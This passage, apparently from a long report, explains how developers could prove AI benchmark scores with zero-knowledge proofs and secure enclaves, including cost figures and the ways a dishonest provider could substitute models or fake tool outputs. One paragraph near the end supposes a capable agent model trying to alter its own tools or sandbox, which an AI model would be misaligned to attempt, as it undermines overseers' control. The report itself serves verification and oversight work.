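They describe three ways to combine the proofs. The simplest is to publish them all in one bundle. Readers can then see every output and calculate other measures, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. But a competitor could use the same outputs to train a copy of the model.

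In the second approach, another proof shows that all the individual proofs are valid and combines their outputs. This is useful on a blockchain, but it takes more computation and still reveals the outputs.

The third approach is to write a custom proof that also calculates the score and reveals nothing else. It needs extra computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score. The developer with 40 secret tasks would have to use this approach, because the model's answers would reveal a lot about the questions.

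South and colleagues reported these results for a single proof:

| Model | Parameters | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for recognising digits | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older design for sequences such as text) | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
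| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 2.0 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The number of parameters in a model is a poor predictor of how long its proof takes to make. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but its proof took about a twentieth of the time because the generator performs fewer operations. Verification is fast for all the models, and a reader can check the nanoGPT proof about 1,000 times faster than the developer can make it.

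A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. At 2,781 seconds per proof, proving a 100-token answer from nanoGPT would take more than three days on one machine. The developer can generate the whole answer first and then prove the tokens in parallel on several machines. These results are from 2024 and did not use graphics cards, and later systems are much faster.

South and colleagues left private benchmarks for later work but described how their system might support them. It could hide the inputs and outputs and publish a hash of the dataset instead. A score on an unknown benchmark means little by itself, but a developer could show improvement by proving the scores of two successive models against the same hash. The developer could also separately prove facts about the hidden tasks, such as that no two of the 40 are identical.

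### Challenging a later answer

A customer may want to know whether the model that earned the score is the one answering her questions. Proving every answer as it is given would be far too slow. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and save the data needed for a proof. If the customer doubts an answer, she sends it back with the question as a challenge. The provider then has to prove that weights with the published hash produce that answer to the question, allowing for rounding.

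The customer can issue challenges at random or when an answer looks suspicious. Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, and the cheaper model's answers always differ from the better one's. The chance that 29 random challenges all miss the substituted answers is 0.9^29, or just under 5%.

To pay for the proofs, South and colleagues propose that the customer pay a fee for each challenge and receive a reward if the provider fails. If one answer in 100 comes from the wrong model, a random challenge succeeds one time in 100, so the reward would have to be about 100 times the fee for the customer to break even.

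A successful proof shows that the provider *can* produce the answer with the right model, which is slightly weaker than showing that it did so at the time. The difference is small for a long essay, because two models rarely write the same one, but larger for short answers. If a cheap model and an expensive one give the same answer to 90% of the customer's multiple-choice questions, the provider can answer them all with the cheap one and still pass most challenges. The provider also has to keep the random seed behind each answer, because without it even an honest provider may be unable to reproduce the answer.

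### Putting the grader inside the proof

When the answers are secret, the proof has to cover the grading as well as the model's computation. Suppose the developer proved only that its hidden model had produced 200 hidden answers, then graded them privately and announced 124 passes. Readers would still have to trust the developer for the score. If the tasks and answers are public, the proof can leave out the grading, because readers can grade the answers themselves.

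The grader doesn't have to return the exact score. In Luck and colleagues' general form, it returns 1 if the error rate is below a stated threshold and 0 otherwise. The developer could use this to prove that the model scored at least 60% without publishing the exact score of 62%.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The grader compares the model's letters with the answer key and counts the matches. For 200 answers, this takes only a few hundred constraints, a tiny fraction of what the model needs. South and colleagues give MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, as an example of a benchmark that suits their system.

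Code is much harder to grade. For HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, South and colleagues explain that a fully private proof would have to show that the model generated every token in the right order and that the resulting program ran correctly and gave the right output. They didn't build such a proof, but one way to do it is to express a simple processor as constraints and prove each instruction the program executes. A test suite that runs for 10 seconds on a 3-gigahertz processor may execute around 30 billion instructions, thousands of times the number of constraints in the nanoGPT proof. Research tasks often involve training a model as part of the test, which would take far more instructions.

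If another language model does the grading, the statement needs a commitment to that model and its prompt, and the proof must also cover all of the model's calculations, which may include reading a long transcript. A developer that grades with another company's model over the internet can't produce this part of the proof because it doesn't have the model's weights.

No one can write a human judge's grading as constraints. Instead, the judge could read the answer and digitally sign the answer's hash together with a grade, and the proof could check the signature and include the grade in the total. This would stop the developer from inventing or changing grades, but readers would still have to trust the judge to be competent and independent.

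Only ten of the developer's 40 tasks have short, fixed answers that a grader can compare with a key. If the developer puts only those comparisons inside the proof, the proof covers the grading of 50 of the 200 runs, and readers have to trust the developer's grading of the other 150.

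## What proofs cost for large models and agent runs

Nearly all the computation needed to prove a score on short answers goes into proving the model's own calculations. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a model with 250,000 parameters. By November 2026, at least two systems could each use a single GPU to prove dozens of tokens a second from models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Agent runs remain much harder to prove because their contexts are long and much of the work happens outside the model.

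### One pass for a whole reply

South and colleagues' method requires a separate proof for every token a model generates. Newer systems need only one proof, because a language model's calculation at each position in a text depends only on the tokens up to that position. The model must generate the reply one token at a time, but once the reply exists, the developer can run the prompt and reply through the model together and get its prediction at every position in a single pass. The proof covers this pass and checks each token of the reply against the prediction at the position before it. For a 900-token prompt and a 100-token reply, the proof covers 999 positions, because the last token doesn't need to be run through the model. A hundred separate proofs would cover about 95,000 positions.

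zkLLM, from 2024, was an early step towards proofs for large models. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, it proved each inference in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. It used sumcheck for the matrix products, lookups for most other steps, and a special protocol for attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. A 2025 system, zkGPT, proved GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

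Both systems calculate modulo primes large enough to hold any number that arises inside the model. They approximate functions such as softmax without defining exactly how the served model should round the results. A customer who receives such a proof still can't tell whether the real service would have chosen the same token.

### FlashProve and Llama 4 Maverick

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere. They tested it on a third-party version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that stores each weight in 4 bits. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 16 billion parameters.

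On one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the program keeps the weights in about 290 GB of ordinary memory and loads them one layer-sized portion at a time. The developer takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 threads or 21 seconds on one, so running 24 single-threaded checks in parallel is faster for large batches.

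By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only that the next token is the one the model ranks highest, so it doesn't prove that the model wrote the whole reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, which makes sense because the pass already covers every position. For stored replies, however, this optional check accepts some tokens that the model did not rank first, and its value depends on how many such exceptions the settings allow. Solberg adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts what remains as a complete reply.

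The GPU time was about 72 times that of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. This comparison uses vLLM's speed at processing prompts. A GPU processes prompts much faster than it generates text because it can handle all of a prompt's tokens at once, so the overhead would be smaller for jobs that mostly generate text.

The improvement over earlier work is still large. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's technical report, that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes Attestable's figures as alpha results on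 one H100, with a window of 16,000 tokens and integer matrix multiplications.

FlashProve hides the weights, but anyone checking the proof needs the prompt and the reply. The developer with 40 secret tasks could give the transcripts to an auditor, who could then confirm that the hidden model wrote the replies. The developer would have to publish the tasks for the public to check the same proofs. Hiding the tasks as well would require another proof, showing that the first proofs are valid and that the hidden replies earned the score.

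The team also used Lean to write machine-checked proofs that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. A slow verifier written in Lean has a formal guarantee that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee, although the two gave the same result on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. An auditor could check a few of the benchmark's proofs with the slow verifier as a precaution.

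### Sable, small primes and leaking weights

Sable, which Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai released the same month, proves a stronger statement about each reply. It shows that a committed integer model produced every token from a given prompt, using a given random seed, and stopped where the rules required. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers, in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents.

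| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion per token | Qwen2.5-32B, all 32 billion parameters per token |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Length of text | Up to 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens, with tests up to 16,384 |
| What the proof checks by default | One top-ranked token | Every token of the reply, the sampling and the stopping rule |
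| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to verify | 21 s on one thread | 19 s on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable looks slower because each token passes through twice as many parameters. The two take about the same time per token for each parameter used.

Sable gets much of its speed from a small prime, about 2.13 billion, which fits in a 32-bit machine word. Small primes make it easier to cheat. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 equals 9, so a dishonest prover could claim that the sum was 9 and pass the check. Sable therefore proves that every number stays within a size limit. The longest sums in an ordinary layer add 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers and reach about 530 million at most, well below the prime.

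Lookups have a related weakness. In a lookup proof, a false entry adds a fraction that nothing in the permitted table can match. However, when working modulo 101, for example, 101 copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a prover that repeats a false entry exactly 101 times goes undetected. A single text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime, so a prover could repeat a false entry enough times to cancel it out. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of about a billion at most, which are too small for a false entry to cancel out.

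Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Its commitment stores the weights in an expanded form with twice as many numbers, and any half of each expanded block is enough to calculate the rest. Every proof reveals a few of these numbers at random positions. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to recover all the weights. The running example's 100 million tokens would need about 24,400 proofs of 4,096 tokens each, so publishing the evidence for one score would reveal the model's weights. Solberg recommends Sable only for models with public weights, and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

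FlashProve's commitment can also be used for only a limited number of requests, but the developer knows the limit in advance. It covers at most 688,127 batches of up to 24 requests each, and the running example would use less than 1% of that.

### A score for the integer model

Like earlier proof systems, FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of an integer version of the model. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, but the same effect occurs with smaller differences. A server also changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it handles together. These differences can change a token, which can then change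 the rest of the reply.

Solberg avoids this by defining every step of the model with whole numbers. The weights are integers from −127 to 127, tables replace functions such as exponentials, and fixed rules determine how to round numbers and break ties. Two computers that follow these rules always get the same tokens. A developer that could choose the tables and scaling constants after the test could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights, so the manifest should include a hash of them next to the weight commitment.

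The integer model differs slightly from the BF16 model. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, its top-ranked token differed from the BF16 model's at 13.7% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of this gap to storing some of the values used in attention in 8 bits. For FlashProve, he reports that the integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

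These differences add up over a long reply. Ticong reports that FlashProve examined 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Even if the two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position, a 500-token reply would match throughout less than 1% of the time, so the mismatches don't suggest that anyone had substituted a model. A developer therefore can't run its benchmark with ordinary floating-point inference and prove the results later with FlashProve's strict check.

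Short tests suggest that the integer model may be almost as capable as the original. Solberg compared two Qwen3 models with their integer versions, which scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss could be greater in an agent run, which is much longer and in which an early mistake can spoil the steps after it.

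The developer could run both versions on all 40 tasks and publish both scores, but 200 runs each would give only a rough comparison. Given the spread of passes in the running example, two batches of 200 runs on the *same* model could easily differ by about 7 points through chance. If the ordinary model scored 65% and the integer model 62%, readers could not tell whether the conversion had done any harm, and the proof would support only the integer model's score.

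### Proving that the sampling was random

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they calculate. A dishonest developer could pick the tokens it wanted and call them random. FlashProve doesn't check sampling. Its strict rule requires the model to take the top-ranked token every time. On a benchmark with 40 tasks and five runs per task, the five runs of each task would be identical unless a tool returned something different, so the benchmark would have 40 distinct results instead of 200.

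Sable includes the random choice in the proof. It derives a seed by hashing the weight commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random value that the customer supplies. The seed determines a number for each token position.

Suppose three tokens have integer weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 2,048, which total 8,192. If the seed gives a number 60% of the way through its range, the chosen point is 4,915. Points 0 to 4,095 belong to the first token and points 4,096 to 6,143 to the second, so the model must output the second token.

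In a benchmark, this value can come from the randomness beacon that dates the runs, so that the developer can't keep trying new values until the model passes. Sable can also fail, though rarely, when a number inside the model goes outside its permitted range. The integer model then has no defined output, and no proof is possible. The manifest should specify that such a run counts as a failure, or the developer could use range errors as an excuse to drop bad runs.

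### FlashProve-Next and ordinary arithmetic

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes the opposite approach and leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's project despite the name. The provider runs its model in ordinary floating point, with normal sampling and all the usual speed improvements, while the software records the values that pass between parts of the calculation. After the reply, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment determines which random parts of the calculation to check, and the provider proves that each one is correct within a permitted rounding error.

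The design lifts several of FlashProve's restrictions. It covers random sampling, hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning, and its weight commitment can be reused indefinitely. But the provider has to prove only a sample, so under the default settings it could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens in every reply, and still pass.

If fraud exceeds the threshold of one half, each sample has at least an even chance of landing on a bad part, so 20 samples would miss it less than once in a million times. Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups because a dishonest provider could make a trivial change, get new samples, and try again up to 2^64 times. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

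These thresholds suit a customer who suspects the provider of using a cheaper model, because switching models usually changes most of the computation. They are too loose for a benchmark. If the model writes 50,000 tokens in a run, the stricter setting would still let the developer replace almost 5,000 of them, enough for several hundred lines of code. A person or a better model could write the difficult part of the solution, and the hidden model could write the rest. Song acknowledges that the system doesn't reliably catch small changes to the output.

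Much of the system is also still at an early stage. Song produced a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in 450 seconds of GPU time, using a lighter mode with 153 samples and randomness from an outside source. Tests on a 4-billion-parameter model covered all 36 layers but used a development setting. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Song ran only one of the system's component checks, with the relevant weights visible.

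Song has not yet proved that the faster version of the software is zero-knowledge, and has left for later the work of hiding what type of model the provider uses. There is more evidence for the rounding limits, which did not reject any honest result in tests on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million rows of other steps.

### The cost of 100 million tokens

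At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about 250 H100-hours for the running example's 100 million tokens. Processing the same input with vLLM would take about three H100-hours. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, the 100 million tokens would cost about $1,600. An organisation that can train its own language model could easily afford either FlashProve's GPU time or Sable's price.

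Checking the proofs is also manageable. FlashProve would produce about 98,000 of them, taking up 1.8 terabytes, and a 24-core machine could check them all in about a day.

Both estimates are lower bounds because they assume that the developer can divide the text into short, independent pieces. In a 500,000-token agent run, the model may draw on a file it read 300,000 tokens earlier. If the developer split the run into 1,024-token pieces, each proof would show what the model would have written without the text before that piece.

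Sable's timings give some idea of how much longer contexts would add. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in one batch, while a single text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. The number of tokens is the same, so the extra 145 seconds must come mainly from attention, in which each token looks back at all the earlier ones. Attention work grows with the square of the length. A rough formula that fits Solberg's timings is

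seconds = 39 + 0.01n + 0.00000072n²

for a text of n tokens. Applying it to 100 million tokens at Solberg's implied price of about $2.50 per GPU-hour gives the following estimates:

| Length of each context | GPU-hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 630 | $1,600 | Measured speed |
| 16,384 tokens | 670 | $1,700 | Measured speed |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,300 | $5,700 | Extrapolation |
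| 500,000 tokens | 10,300 | $26,000 | Extrapolation |

The last two rows cover lengths far beyond any that Solberg tested, and a prover might run out of memory long before reaching them. If the hidden model used 320 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as Qwen2.5-32B, the total cost would probably rise about tenfold. Even $260,000 might be acceptable for an important safety claim, but no published system can yet prove such a run.

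The work of proving a run also depends on how the scaffold manages its context. If it only adds text to the end, one pass can cover the whole run, even though the model processed the early parts hundreds of times. If it replaces old messages with a summary whenever the context fills up, the proof needs another pass for each new version, because the model has to process the new text from the beginning. A scaffold that rewrites its context at every step could multiply the number of tokens to prove.

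### Tool outputs and files

During an agent run, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the output becomes part of the model's context. A proof of the model's calculations takes that output as given. Suppose that in a 500,000-token run the model writes 50,000 tokens and the other 450,000 come from files and tools. The developer has to prove all 500,000 positions, but the proof shows only where the model's 50,000 tokens came from. The rest could include a fake search result containing the solution. Song says FlashProve-Next isn't meant to establish that tool outputs are true.

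Someone could cheat just as effectively by hiding an instruction at the start of the model's input. Solberg requires the verifier to have the full text the model read, including any system prompt, because a hidden introduction can make the same model write something quite different. When the tasks are secret, the proof itself would have to show that the text began with only the committed task and scaffold prompts.

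A hash-chained transcript can fix the order and content of everything that follows. The scaffold turns each message, whether from the model or a tool, into a salted hash e_i and computes

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} || e_i),

starting with h_0, a hash of the manifest, the task number and the random seed. Changing message 12 changes h_12 and every later value. If the developer sends these values to a public log during the run, it can't later remove a failed command or insert a helpful hint. FlashProve-Next includes a similar link between turns in a conversation: each proof refers to the state that the previous turn left behind.

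For an agent, the proof of step i also has to show that the scaffold built the model's context from messages 1 to i − 1 according to the committed rules. This is easy if the scaffold only joins the messages. If it selects files, shortens long outputs or removes old messages, the proof also has to cover the code that does this.

The chain preserves a tool output even if it is false. One remedy is to run the tools on an auditor's machine, which signs each output before returning it. The developer can keep the weights on its own hardware and send only the model's commands. The proof then covers both the auditor's signatures and the model's calculations. This stops the developer from inventing tool outputs, but the auditor sees the tasks, and readers have to trust that it ran the commands honestly.

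### Proving that a program ran

A proof of program execution can replace trust in the machine that ran the tools. The prover runs the program on a simple simulated processor, which specialists call a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and records the processor's state after every instruction. Suppose a program puts 7 in register A, puts 5 in register B, and then adds B to A:

| After instruction | A | B |
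|---|---|---|
| 1. Put 7 in A | 7 | 0 |
| 2. Put 5 in B | 7 | 5 |
| 3. Add B to A | 12 | 5 |

The proof shows that each row follows from the one above it under the next instruction of the committed program. For programs that use memory, it also shows that every read returns the last value written to that address. The developer could use such a proof to show that the committed tests returned "38 passed, 2 failed" on the exact files the model wrote. The hash of those files would come from the transcript, so the developer couldn't substitute a better solution for the one the model submitted.

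If the prover handles a million instructions a second, it would need more than eight hours to prove the 30 billion instructions in a 10-second test. Agents often run their tests dozens of times. The developer could save money by proving only the final test, but this would leave the earlier outputs, which guided the model to its solution, unproved.

Some tools don't fit this approach, however much compute is available. A virtual machine can prove what a program does with a web page, but not that the page came from the website. It also can't prove how long a program took to run, so the 10 speed-up tasks in the running example would need a different score or someone trusted to measure the time.

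### Training inside a task

Many AI research tasks require the agent to train another model, and that training can take far more computation to prove than the agent's own output. Suppose a task involves training a small network with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the network, because it includes calculating how to adjust each weight. If a prover could match FlashProve's speed per parameter, proving this training run would take about 46 H100-hours. Proving the agent's own 500,000 tokens would take about 1.3 hours, ignoring the extra computation for a long context.

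To compare 20 settings, a model would have to train the small network 20 times, bringing the total to more than 900 hours for one attempt at one task. The estimate is also optimistic because training normally uses floating point. Small rounding differences can grow over thousands of updates, so an integer version might produce a noticeably different network.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more hopeful about proofs of training in general. They want to support rules based on the computing power used to train a model, which currently depend on developers reporting their own figures. A proof of training could support a benchmark result, but it would also need to connect the trained network to the agent's transcript. Until that is practical, the transcript can record hashes of the training code, the data and the finished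 network. An auditor can then test the network directly, even without proof of how the agent obtained it.

### Proving a random sample

The developer can reduce the computation by proving only some of the steps. It first commits to every transcript, and a later beacon value determines which steps it has to prove. Suppose the model really passed 104 of the 200 runs, and the developer falsified one step in each of 20 failed runs to reach 124. If each run has 250 steps, there are 20 false steps among 50,000. A random check of 500 steps, or 1%, would find at least one false step only 18% of the time. To raise that chance to 95%, the check would have to cover about 14% of all the steps.

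Steps are also awkward to prove separately. The model's choice at step 200 depends on the whole context, so a complete proof of that step has to include a pass over everything before it. The developer could instead commit to the attention values cached from earlier steps and use them as inputs. This would take less computation, but the proof would depend on values that nobody had checked unless the sample included them.

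Choosing whole runs is simpler. To have at least a 95% chance of catching one of the 20 false runs, the developer would have to prove 27 of the 200, or 13.5 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about 34 H100-hours instead of 250, again ignoring long contexts. The selected runs would still need signed tool outputs or proofs of execution, because the developer could otherwise put the false step in a tool output.

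A sample is much less likely to reveal a small fraud. If the developer falsified only 4 runs, raising the score by 2 points, a check of 27 runs would miss all four about 56% of the time. That may be acceptable when a model scores far above its competitors, but 2 points could decide whether it crosses a safety threshold.

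## Enclaves and cheaper checks

A developer that cannot yet prove a 500,000-token agent run can still perform the run inside an enclave and publish the score with an attestation. The model keeps its ordinary arithmetic and most of its speed, and the tools and grader can run beside it, but readers have to trust the company that made the chip and the people who reviewed the software. Other methods need no special hardware and check either a fingerprint of the model's calculation or a random part of the calculation, using a small fraction of the computation needed for a full proof.

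### From a chip's key to a signed score

Suppose an outside evaluator has written the 40 tasks, so that the evaluator and the developer each have a secret to protect. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe similar procedures for this case. Combined, they work like this:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. These hashes are the measurements.
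2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves its encrypted memory.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the temporary public key and a random number that the evaluator or the developer has just supplied. Its signing key comes from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for it.
4. Each side checks the signature and its random number, and compares the measurements with those of the software it agreed to.
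5. The developer encrypts its weights, then encrypts the decryption key so that only the enclave can recover it. The evaluator does the same with the tasks and the grading code.
6. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything it has received, then runs the test in a sandbox (a restricted area that keeps the submitted code away from the rest of the system).
7. The chip signs a second report that links the score to the hashes of the weights, tasks and grading code. The parties publish this report in a public log.

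The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report, as it does in a timestamp request. Without the temporary key, the operator could show a genuine report from an enclave and then redirect the data to an ordinary computer.

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show what it does. To make the measurement meaningful, the publisher has to release source code that always compiles to the same bytes, so that anyone can rebuild the software and compare the hashes. If one person gets a different hash and publishes it, that exposes a substituted version. The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode, are closed source, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are at least the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to target one victim.

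An enclave can also recompute the commitments that the developer published before the test. The developer sends the salts with the files, and the evaluation program checks that the weights match C_W and the tasks match their root. The program runs on an ordinary processor, so plain SHA-256 is fast enough, and the developer doesn't need hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs.

Schnabl and colleagues extend the method to cover the model's use after testing. A second enclave loads the model, checks that the model's hash matches the one in the test report, and attaches an attestation to every reply. A customer can then see that the tested model produced the reply, without sending a challenge and waiting for a proof.

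### What may leave the enclave

An enclave can run a program that sends the model's weights to a stranger, and the attestation will still correctly identify that program. The developer and the evaluator therefore both have to approve the code before they send in their secrets. But the code may itself be secret, because the developer's code for running the model can reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's grading code can reveal what the tasks test.

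Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code from the other. The hidden parts may call only functions on an approved list, such as matrix multiplication and addition in PyTorch, an open-source library for neural networks. None of these functions has network access, so the hidden code can't send the other side's data out of the enclave. A program checks that the hidden code calls only approved functions before the other side gives its approval.

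A larger permitted output also gives dishonest grading code more room to leak the model's weights. The number of passes in 200 runs can take 201 values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. Publishing the number of passes for each of the 40 tasks would raise this to about 103 bits, still far too little to leak a model. The transcripts of all the runs, at 100 million tokens, could hold around 200 megabytes, enough for part of the weights. But an evaluator who receives only the score can't read the failed runs to find out whether a broken task caused the failures.

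Some audits need much more than a score. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave provider, describes a design it worked on with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The design lets auditors record and change a model's internal values during a test, and it restricts and monitors the data they can export.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to read the data or fake the result, and that most users can reasonably assume they won't. They don't claim that enclaves remove the need for trust. The signing secrets must also stay inside the chip, and the manufacturer must protect the keys it uses to certify them.

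A reader of the published score must also trust that someone competent reviewed the code, including any parts the reader can't see, and that any outside service used to check the attestation did so honestly. Researchers have shown that physical attacks can break the protection of enclaves, so the reader must also trust whoever has access to the machine.

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model acting as an agent tried to alter its tools or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This would need extra software, because an enclave normally measures programs only as they load. A later change in memory would go unnoticed unless something measured the software again.

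### Trials with stand-in secrets

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) proposed private benchmarking methods for different levels of trust between the model's owner and the dataset's owner. They built a working system and described its overhead as "negligible" with enclaves and "tractable" with cryptography. *TRUCE* also considers how to audit a hidden dataset, since a benchmark that nobody can see may be a poor one.

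Later in 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly tested an enclave, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. It used no real secrets. The public model GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's data. The computation ran on an Nvidia H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

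The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. Writing and approving the computation took the rest. These two steps would take up a much smaller share of a test of 100 million tokens, but a real test would also involve lawyers and a much longer code review.

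Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of an older kind of enclave, which has no GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's cloud:

| | Enclave, processor only | Same number of cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
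| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. It cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. At these rates, the running example's 100 million tokens would cost $5,800 and take one machine more than 20 months, even with a model far too weak for the tasks. The H100, the first GPU to support enclaves, removes most of this cost.

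### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluator and the model's owner both had real secrets. Until then, either the evaluator had to show its prompts to the owner, or the owner had to hand over the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare showing the prompts to letting a student see the exam questions. *Double Blind Evals* is the technical report on the test.

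The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. Two evaluators tested it separately:

| | AVERI's test | Singapore AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Prompts | A selection from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons | The institute's own private set |
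| Subject | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime | Attempts to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context |

No model had ever processed AILuminate's reserve prompts, which made them valuable and easy to spoil. If Google had run them through its normal service, its servers would have received them as plain text.

For AVERI's test, Google supplied a cloud machine with one H100 and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. The weights went into the enclave through an encrypted connection, and OpenMined's PySyft software managed code submission and approval. AVERI encrypted its prompts beforehand, decrypted the model's responses afterwards, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and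 Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 Nvidia article. They do not report measuring it in the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than limited computing power does.

They also report that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and that the approved list of functions didn't cover all of it, because Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary parts. Rewriting the software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about these gaps and accepted the arrangement.

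Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly either, because each build needs private signing keys. Google does publish the system's source code and expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more in combination. The usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud provider having no reason to work against the user. In this pilot, AVERI wanted to protect its prompts from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and checked the attestation. The arrangement probably gives good protection against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, but it gives much less against a company determined to read them.

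The paper reports no benchmark scores, so the public has no result to check. AVERI's staff also graded the responses outside the enclave, so the hardware could not verify those grades. The pilot shows that two organisations can agree on such a test and complete it, which the 2024 trial with GPT-2 did not establish.

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need the memory of at least 13 H100s. The developer's newest model would probably need an enclave that spans many machines, which Trask and colleagues leave for later work. The timing of messages between the GPUs could also reveal something about the model, even when the messages are encrypted.

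### Fingerprints of a calculation

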